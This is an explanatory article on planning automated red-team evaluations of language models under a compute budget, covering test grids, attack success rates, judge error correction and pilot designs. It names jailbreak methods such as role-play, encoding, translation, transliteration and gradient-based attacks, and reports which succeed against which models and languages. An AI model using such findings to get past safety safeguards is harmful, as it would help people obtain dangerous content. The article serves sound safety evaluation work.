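# Choosing which red-team tests to run when the full test grid is too large

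## The test grid and the compute budget

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out where its safeguards fail. The evaluator picks something the model should refuse to do, such as help with a fraud, and tries to get it to comply. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that OpenAI employed panels of human testers before it released GPT-4. Human testers are inventive but expensive, so evaluators increasingly use software to generate the attacks, send them to the model and score the replies.

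Automated red-teaming can try any attack on any model, in any language, with any harmful request, as many times as the evaluator likes. The number of possible tests is the product of these options, so running them all soon costs more than anyone will pay. Evaluators therefore run only some of the tests, and their conclusions depend on which ones they choose.

### What happens in one run

A run is one attempt on one harmful request, together with its judged outcome. The request usually comes from a published list. An attack method changes how the request is presented, for example by wrapping it in a role-play, encoding it, translating it or spreading it over a conversation. The model under test, called the target model, then responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model.

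The same set of responses could give quite different attack success rates depending on the judge's rule for what counts as a success. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for red-teaming, used a language model to score each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted only a 5 as a success. A response with plainly violating content that stopped short of full compliance scored 4, and so counted as a failed attack. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of attacks in 18 languages, used a much looser rule and counted any response that its judge did not classify as a refusal as a success.

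### Why the outcome is random

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can vary, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services still return different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, even though this setting should make the output repeatable.

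Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change when the same request is repeated. He sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different tries. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistent verdicts from the judge. These were bare requests with no attack applied, so the percentages may not carry over to a red-team test. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a single run as conclusive.

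### Factors, cells and interactions

A factor is something the evaluator varies, such as language. Its levels are the values it takes, such as Thai or French. A cell is one combination of levels, such as one role-play attack against one model in Thai. The full grid is the set of all possible cells for the chosen factors and levels. A repeat, or seed, is another run of the same request in the same cell.

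A cell's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds, with one attempt per request. If each request is run several times, the evaluator averages over all the runs. A different measure, success within K attempts, counts a request as a success if any of its K runs succeeds, so it is never lower than the ASR and is often much higher.

Suppose an evaluator tests one model with two attacks in two languages and finds these rates (the numbers are invented):

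| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10% | 30% |
| Encoding | 20% | 40% |

Switching from English to Thai adds 20 points under either attack, so the main effect of language, meaning the average change when language changes level, is 20 points. Likewise, the main effect of switching from role-play to encoding is 10 points. Because the two effects add here, someone who had run only the other three cells could have predicted the 40% in the last cell by starting from 10% and adding 20 points for Thai and 10 for encoding.

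If that last cell were 10% instead, Thai would still add 20 points under role-play but would subtract 10 under encoding. The main effect of language would fall to 5 points, an average that describes neither attack. The cell would also be 30 points below the 40% predicted by adding the separate effects. This gap is an interaction, the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects.

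Such interactions occur in real tests and can be very large. On the model Aya-Expanse-8B, Ifebi and colleagues found that plain translation into Korean had an ASR of 14%, while transliteration (respelling the translated request in another script) had 98%. In Yoruba, transliteration had an ASR of 0% on the same model. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models and found a similar interaction between attack and model. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many candidate prompts averaged 50.9%, while attacks that refine a prompt using the target's replies averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order reversed, with 45.0% for sampling and 71.5% for refinement.

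Language can also change the rankings. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* Widely used languages were safer than rarer ones under ordinary harmful requests but more vulnerable under adversarial ones. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compares four models in only US English and Mexican Spanish, and their ranking still changes with the language. This complicates any attempt to save runs by skipping cells, because every way of doing so assumes something about how the skipped cells relate to the ones that were run.

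### A grid of 480 cells

One constructed example will serve throughout. An evaluator has 12 attack methods, 5 models and 8 languages, with 100 harmful requests per cell and 10 repeats per request:

- 12 × 5 × 8 = 480 cells
- 480 × 100 = 48,000 combinations of cell and request
- 48,000 × 10 = 480,000 runs

The budget is 24,000 runs, or 5% of the total. An even spread gives each cell 50 runs, where the full grid has 1,000. Those 50 runs could be 50 different requests tried once each or 5 requests tried ten times each. Alternatively, the evaluator could complete 24 cells and leave the other 456 empty.

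Each added factor multiplies the number of runs needed. Suppose the evaluator also tests each model under four defence settings, one with no added protection and three with different kinds of filter. The grid grows to 1,920 cells and 1.92 million runs. The budget covers 1.25% of those runs, or 12.5 per cell. Another four-level factor, say temperature, brings the grid to 7,680 cells and leaves about three runs for each.

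Real test matrices are of comparable size. The framework of Wang and colleagues contains 37 attacks, and their results tables report 35 attacks on one group of ten models and 26 attacks on another ten, which makes 610 cells. The reported rates move in steps of half a percentage point, as they would with 200 requests per cell. If so, the tables summarise about 122,000 attack attempts. Set beside two of the other studies, the matrix looks like this:

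| | Attacks | Models | Languages | Requests per cell | Tries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed grid | 12 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 35 or 26 | 20 | 1 | 200 (inferred) | 1 (inferred) |
| Ifebi and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 18 | 385 | 1 |
| Larsen | none | 4 | 1 | 876 | 20 |

Each of the real studies covers some dimensions broadly but includes only one level of others, or leaves them out. Wang and colleagues test the most attacks and models, but they include language only as one of the attacks. Crossing their 610 cells with eight languages and ten repeats would take 9.76 million attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which uses a fixed library of 30 attacks, describes running a whole library in every setting as often prohibitively expensive or infeasible.

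### What the budget pays for

So far, every run has counted as one unit, but runs use very different amounts of compute because a run can include calls to several models, and some attacks make many calls before they finish.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, break the cost into parts. They estimate the computation in one pass through a model as about twice its number of parameters times the number of tokens. For an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, one step costs

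$$c \approx 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A$$

where *N* is a model's parameter count and *L* a length in tokens. The first term is the target writing its response, the second is the judge and the third is the attacking model. An attack that fills in a fixed template has no third term.

The judge's term is large. In their experiments, the target wrote about 180 to 320 tokens per response, while the judge processed about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens of input. If the two models are the same size, the formula implies that judging a response takes roughly six to twelve times as much computation as generating it. *AutoRISE* (2026), which describes an automated system for developing attacks, reports that judging took 54% to 72% of the spending on model calls, with three judges for every sample. If the three cost the same, using only one would still leave judging with 28% to 46% of the smaller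 bill.

Some attacks use more compute than others, mainly because they do more searching. A template attack can send a single prompt. Other attacks try hundreds of variants, or hold a long conversation in which each call includes the earlier turns. When Wang and colleagues measured token usage against GPT-5.2, the lightest methods needed under 200,000 tokens in total and the heaviest, a method that mutates prompts, needed 9.44 million. The number of calls was a poor substitute for the number of tokens, since one conversational attack made about an eighth as many calls as the heaviest method but used about two-thirds as many tokens.

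Attacks that compute gradients inside the target need a lot of compute because each step evaluates many candidate prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to run a template or rewriting attack on 200 requests against one model, and 3 to 10 GPU-hours for a gradient-based attack. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The constructed budget of 24,000 runs equals 120 such batches. At those rates, it would take as few as 60 GPU-hours if every attack used templates or rewriting, and as many as 1,200 if every attack used gradients.

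The compute a test uses also depends on the target. An evaluator who keeps trying attacks until one succeeds needs more attempts against a resistant model. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, one fixed order of attacks, with at most five attempts per request, used 1,366 tokens per request against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 3,535 against GPT-5.2. When a safety filter was added to GPT-5.2, it used 13,321.

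The budget should also cover human checking, because automated judges make mistakes and somebody should compare their verdicts with a human reading of a sample of the responses. Purpura and colleagues note that the expense of human annotation limits the number and variety of test cases an evaluator can have. On the constructed grid, reading one response per cell at two minutes each would take 16 hours, and far longer if the evaluator had to find readers for eight languages.

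### What the evaluator wants to know

An evaluator might use the 24,000 runs to estimate an average, such as the ASR over all 480 cells. They might also use them to compare how well two models resist attack, to test whether a new attack beats an old one, or to find failures that developers can fix before release. These aims call for different designs. Estimating an average requires a fair sample of the whole grid, and a comparison requires testing both models or attacks under the same conditions. A search for failures works best when it follows up on cells where failures have begun to appear.

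Finding failures can conflict with estimating the average ASR. Suppose that ten of the 480 cells have an ASR of 80% and the other 470 have 10%, so the grid average is about 11.5%. An evaluator looking for failures discovers the ten weak cells and runs them completely, using 10,000 runs, then spreads the remaining 14,000 over the other cells. About 9,400 of the 24,000 runs will succeed. This 39% success rate is good for a search, but it greatly overstates the grid average unless the evaluator reweights the results.

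Even within a search, the amount of testing needed depends on the aim. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that finding a jailbreak that works once is easy, but proving that it works reliably takes much more testing. Its simulated attacker therefore screens candidates with a few quick attempts and fully verifies only the promising ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, describes a related choice between breadth and depth. With 50 hours of testing time, 50 testers could spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks, or 5 experts could spend ten hours each on a single type. The broad plan better represents the range of possible attacks, while the deep one produces harder tests that can distinguish between strong models. The choice depends on the exact quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, so the evaluator has to settle that before allocating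 any runs.

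## Stating what the test is meant to estimate

On the constructed grid, "the attack success rate" could refer to many quantities. It could be an average over all 480 cells, or an average that gives more weight to languages with more users. It could allow one attempt per request or ten. The estimand is the exact quantity the evaluator wants to know, including the cells and requests it averages over.

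The estimand determines which runs are useful. For example, if a cell's 50 runs each use a different request, they cannot show how often an attack succeeds within ten attempts at the same request. An evaluator who chooses the estimand only after seeing the results may lack the necessary runs, and will also be tempted to pick the definition that gives the most striking number.

### What an attack success rate measures

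Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw. They begin with an analogy from medicine. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. Suppose also that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Each difference is a fact about one study. To call the new treatment better, doctors have to generalise from the patients in the trial to other patients, and they have to argue that three-year survival is the right thing to compare. They would reject a study that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year under the other. The paper shows that red-teamers have published comparisons with much the same fault.

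To prevent this, Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to write down a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which defines exactly which responses count as undesirable
- a distribution of goals *D*, which defines the population of harmful requests and how often each kind occurs
- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as access to the target model while preparing the attack

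Together these define a true success probability, α. The evaluator never observes α directly, but uses a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals. The ASR is therefore an estimate of α.

Two ASRs are then comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that their estimands are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the ASRs estimate those estimands accurately. Accurate measurement doesn't help if the definition is bad. For example, an evaluator could define an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

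The list of requests can also fail to match the distribution of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of attacks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests. A high ASR on such a list partly reflects answers to harmless requests.

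### One attempt against 392

The paper's main example of incoherent estimands concerns two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Their method varies the settings that control how the model samples its text. They drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response and the judge ruled only on that one, so the ASR roughly measures how often at least one of the 392 responses succeeded. GCG refines a piece of text attached to the request over 500 steps, and they generated a single response to the final version.

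If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 is therefore almost certain to count as a success for one attack but has a 1% chance of counting for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 versions GCG produced along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

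They also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while success within 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. The two measures diverged because higher temperatures spread the chance of success over more requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% whether the attacker tries once or 49 times. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each attempt, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds within 49 attempts. Nobody can therefore predict success over many attempts from the average single-attempt rate alone.

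Repeated sampling can rival elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues gave 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but sent each unmodified request only once as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries as well, at temperature 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported success rate of 88%, give or take 4 points, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not firm evidence either way. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But an unequal number of tries would distort a comparison on any model, and an evaluator can avoid this by giving the baseline as many tries as the attack.

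A test with several attacks involves a similar choice. If three attacks each succeed on a different 20 of 100 requests, the best single attack has an ASR of 20%, while an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using the name "Top-1" for both quantities. They also distinguish testing an attack on the requests used to tune it from testing it on new requests, since tuning can make the attack look stronger on the original requests than it would be in general.

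### Weights over the cells

Any average over cells assigns them weights, and the plain mean of a results table weights them equally, which is a choice even if the evaluator never thought about it. The invented figures below show how much the choice of weights can matter for two models tested in the grid's eight languages.

| | Share of use | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 8% | 16% |
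| Spanish | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| French | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| Japanese | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| Korean | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Thai | 3% | 26% | 16% |
| Swahili | 1.5% | 34% | 16% |
| Yoruba | 0.5% | 42% | 16% |
| **Equal average** | | **20.0%** | **16.0%** |
| **Average weighted by use** | | **10.4%** | **16.0%** |

Model B is safer on the equal average and model A is safer on the weighted one. Both averages are correct, but they estimate different things. The equal average gives protection in Yoruba the same weight as protection in English. The weighted average estimates how often a harmful request succeeds in ordinary use, if harmful requests are spread across languages in the same way as other requests. An attacker who can translate would choose Yoruba and succeed 42% of the time against model A, so an evaluator worried about determined attackers may want the highest success rate in any language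 instead of either average.

Language technology researchers have already faced this choice. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) describes a family of averages in which a parameter τ sets how much a language's number of speakers counts. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark that tracks progress across languages, reports the averages at both ends of this family: τ = 0, which weights all languages equally, and τ = 1, which weights them by number of speakers. Reporting both takes little extra work if the evaluator has enough runs in every language.

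Changing the weights doesn't always change the ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 models on a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, using three sets of weights fixed in advance. One set weighted subjects equally, another weighted them by number of questions, and the third gave extra weight to scientific subjects. The scores changed but the ranking did not. Red-team rankings are probably less stable, since *Same Model, Different Weakness* found that model rankings reversed between just two languages.

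The weights also affect how the runs should be divided among languages. Splitting the 24,000 runs evenly gives each language 3,000, or 50 per cell. Splitting them in proportion to use gives Yoruba 120, or two per cell. That would do little harm to the weighted average, where Yoruba has little weight, but one-eighth of the equal average would then rest on very little data.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. If a model has a higher ASR on requests about adult content than on requests about hate speech, whoever wrote the requests may have made the first set easier. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the comparison becomes meaningful if each set reflects the harmful requests that real users send. It then shows which kind of harm gets through more often in practice, though not which kind the model is inherently worse at refusing.

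### These 12 attacks or attacks in general

Suppose the average ASR over the grid is 20%. The evaluator could report that these 12 attacks succeed 20% of the time, or that jailbreaks in general do. In statistical terms, the first claim treats the attacks as fixed levels, and the second treats them as sampled levels, drawn from a larger population of attacks.

The uncertainty can be much larger when the attacks are treated as a sample than when they are treated as fixed. If the attacks, models, languages and requests are all fixed, the only uncertainty comes from which runs the evaluator happened to make and how they turned out. With 24,000 runs spread evenly over the cells, the 95% margin of error on the grid average is at most about 0.6 percentage points. If the attacks are instead a sample, and their individual attack success rates (ASRs) have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard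 error of their mean would be 20/√12, or about 5.8 points, even if the evaluator knew all 12 ASRs exactly. The 95% margin would then be about 13 points, and the evaluator could reduce it only by testing more attacks, not by making more runs on the same 12.

Even the 13-point margin assumes that the 12 attacks are a random sample. In practice, evaluators choose attacks that have been influential or have available code, and researchers tend to publish attacks that work. Random sampling is not possible because no list exists of all possible attacks, including those nobody has invented yet. A claim about attacks in general therefore depends on an argument that these 12 are typical, and the margin of error does not include the error that would result if they are not.

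The evaluator has to make the same choice, fixed or sampled, for each factor. The five models are usually fixed, because the evaluator wants to know about those five. The eight languages are fixed if they are the ones a product supports, and sampled if the claim is about languages in general. Requests are nearly always a sample, because the evaluator wants to know about more than the 100 tested. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58% for new requests from the same population. They add that real harmful requests may come from a different population, which would make the true uncertainty larger. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that the US standards agency NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over a broader population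 of similar ones.

With these choices made, the evaluator can write the estimand for the constructed grid. It could be the average probability that a single attempt at the models' default settings gets a fully compliant response to a request from the population that the 100 requests represent. The average would be over these 12 attacks, 5 models and 8 languages, all weighted equally.

### How judge error imitates a real effect

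That sentence refers to responses that really are compliant, but the evaluator counts responses that the judge labels compliant. Two rates describe the judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels successful.

A fraction α of attempts really succeed, and the judge counts TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR of those. Adding the two gives the ASR that the evaluator should expect to see:

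$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
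|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each system, but most are missed successes on system A and false alarms on system B. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

The same example works with languages or attacks in place of systems. Suppose that 20% of attacks truly succeed in both French and Thai, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% in both. If its FPR is 5% in French and 20% in Thai, the expected ASRs are 22% and 34%. The evaluator would see a 12-point main effect of language even though the true success rates are equal. With 3,000 runs in each language, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance, and more runs would make it look more certain. If the extra false positives occurred only with encoding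 attacks in Thai, they would look like an interaction between attack and language.

Judges do seem to vary in this way. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which government AI institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages and compared an automated judge with human readers. The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, and on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content, which the judge often marked as safe, lowering the ASR. Each language had only a few human readers, so some of the variation may reflect how strict those readers were.

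Many evaluations would not detect such differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that assessed the judge's reliability in English or reported it for all languages combined. Using several judges does not reliably solve this problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges across languages, even though individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves.

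Judge error also varies with the attack and the model. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that the gap between their ASRs reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. At least one judge must be wrong in those cases, though the comparison can't show which. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels, all for responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. On unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. These low accuracies apply to this difficult subset, not to all responses. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR fell to the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that humans had confirmed. That attack tries many variations of a request, which gives the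 judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

Correcting such errors can overturn a published conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human readers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had understated Claude's resistance by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

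### Correcting for the judge

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the two equally safe systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both of which equal 0.5. Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

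To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. The sample must include responses that the judge passed as safe, because otherwise it contains no missed successes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, for a judge with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 30% and a measured rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited runs. The corrected rate in this example is zero, since false alarms alone would produce the measured 30%. They suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how many real successes and how many real failures to label.

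On the constructed grid, 200 labels at two minutes each would take under seven hours. If the judge's errors differ by language, the evaluator needs 200 labels for each of the eight languages, which would take 53 hours. If they differ for every combination of attack and language, the evaluator needs 19,200 labels, which would take 640 hours. The evaluator will probably have to assume that error rates are the same across some factors, and should use the labels for the comparisons that matter most.

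That assumption can do more harm than leaving the results uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. One judge's raw scores put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was close to useless on one model's answers, with a TPR − FPR of about 0.09, and much better on the other's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. An alternative method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly identified the better model but overstated the gap. Fiedler recommends checking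 the judge on each model before sharing error rates, and weakening the claim if the checks show problems. The questions were not about safety, but the same arithmetic applies to an ASR.

### Tests that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red-teaming is done instead to find examples that show a failure is possible (existence proofs), or kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. An evaluator who wants to show developers that a model will help with a fraud in Thai needs only one genuine example. For this purpose, it doesn't matter how the languages are weighted or whether the 12 attacks represent all attacks. The evaluator still needs a clear success criterion, and a person should read the response to rule out a false alarm from the judge.

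## Using a pilot to learn which factors matter

After choosing an estimand, an evaluator can save many runs by fixing a factor at one level, but this is only safe if the other levels would have given much the same answer. The evaluator rarely knows this in advance, and a small pilot can help them find out. The pilot is fully crossed, meaning that it takes a few levels of each factor and runs every combination of them.

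On the constructed grid, a pilot might cover 4 of the 12 attacks, 3 of the 5 models and 3 of the 8 languages, which makes 36 cells. With 20 requests per cell and 2 repeats per request, it needs 1,440 runs, or 6% of the budget.

Changing one factor at a time would take fewer tests, since the evaluator could start from one baseline cell and try every other level once with only seven more cells. But this design cannot reveal interactions. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) found such interactions in programming tasks when they ran all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 problems with five OpenAI models. On GPT-4o-mini, asking for JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency together lowered performance by 12.2 percentage points more than the sum of the three separate effects.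 The two GPT-4.1 models showed little of this effect, so a pilot on those models alone would have missed it.

### Dividing up the variation

The cells of a pilot will have different ASRs. Variance decomposition divides those differences among the factors, their interactions and chance. With two factors, attack and language, it treats each cell's rate as a sum:

$$\text{rate} = \text{overall average} + \text{attack effect} + \text{language effect} + \text{interaction} + \text{noise}$$

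In the invented example from the first section, in the version with an interaction, role-play succeeds on 10% of requests in English and 30% in Thai, and encoding succeeds on 20% and 10%. The overall average is 17.5%. Role-play averages 20% and encoding 15%, so each attack is 2.5 points from the overall average. English averages 15% and Thai 20%, so each language is also 2.5 points from it. Adding the effects of role-play and Thai to the overall average gives a predicted rate of 17.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 22.5% for role-play in Thai. The actual rate is 30%, so the interaction is 7.5 points. The other three cells are also 7.5 points above or below their predicted rates.

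Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Attack contributes 2.5² = 6.25, language contributes another 6.25, and the interaction contributes 7.5² = 56.25. The interaction's share is therefore 56.25/68.75, or 82%. In the other version of the example, where encoding succeeds 40% of the time in Thai, the interaction disappears:

| Encoding in Thai | Attack | Language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
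| 40% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |

In a real pilot, some of the differences between cells are due to chance. Repeats let the evaluator estimate how much, because any difference between two runs of the same request in the same cell is noise. Without repeats, the evaluator can't separate noise from the most complex interaction. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, collected only one score for each of its 14,400 combinations of 300 writers, 2 tasks and 24 versions of the scoring software. Its analysis therefore had to treat the four-way interaction and the noise as a single residual.

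The harmful requests are also a factor, and often a large one. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model of attack success and estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants, on the log-odds scale. With that prompt variance, if a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds 63% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder succeeds 4% of the time. A pilot should therefore use the same requests in every cell, so that differences between requests aren't mistaken for differences between attacks or languages.

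### Predicting the reliability of a larger test

Generalizability theory uses a pilot's variance estimates to predict how reliable a larger test would be. It comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends partly on which questions and examiner they happen to get. A generalizability study estimates the variances, and a decision study then uses them to predict how reliable the marks would be with more questions or examiners.

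Suppose the evaluator wants to compare models' average ASRs. The generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_A} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ML}}{n_L} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_R}{n_A n_L}}$$

Here σ²_M is the variance between the models' true averages. σ²_MA measures how much the differences between models change from attack to attack, and σ²_ML does the same for languages. σ²_R covers the three-way interaction and noise. *n_A* and *n_L* are the numbers of attacks and languages. A *G* near 1 means testing with new attacks and languages would give nearly the same differences between models. A *G* near 0 means the observed differences mostly reflect the particular attacks and languages in the test.

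Suppose the pilot gives variances of 40, 120, 60 and 200 (in squared percentage points, and invented). With the same number of runs per cell, the formula predicts:

| Attacks | Languages | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 30 + 20 + 17 = 67 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 + 7.5 + 6 = 44 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 3 | 10 + 20 + 6 = 36 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 + 7.5 + 2 = 20 | 0.67 |

The formula omits the main effect of attack because that effect shifts every model's ASR equally, so it doesn't change the differences between models. It matters if the evaluator wants to report the ASR itself, and a related measure, the index of dependability, counts it as error. The formula also assumes that the attacks and languages are samples from larger sets. If the claim covers only these 12 attacks, the interaction between model and attack is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, not error.

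*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses this kind of calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to safety judging. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four target models, using several wordings of the judging prompt. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed under 0.5%.

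Messing then projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many measurements. A full factorial design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 times as many measurements as the one-judge, one-wording design and cut the error by only another 5%. In a separate check, a small pilot led to broadly the same recommendations as a full run eight times its size.

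### Safety scores with and without scaffolds

A scaffold is software that wraps a model and controls what text it receives and how often it runs. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change measured safety, using GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models worked in four configurations:

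- direct, with no scaffold
- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons and can use simple tools
- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into subtasks and combines the results

Crossing 2,617 questions with six models and four configurations gave 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from the wrong Gemini model, which left no sycophancy data for Gemini 3 Pro. Each response counted as either safe or unsafe. The benchmarks did not include jailbreaks, so the percentages are not a guide to how red-team results would divide, but the same analysis applies to any grid.

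| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

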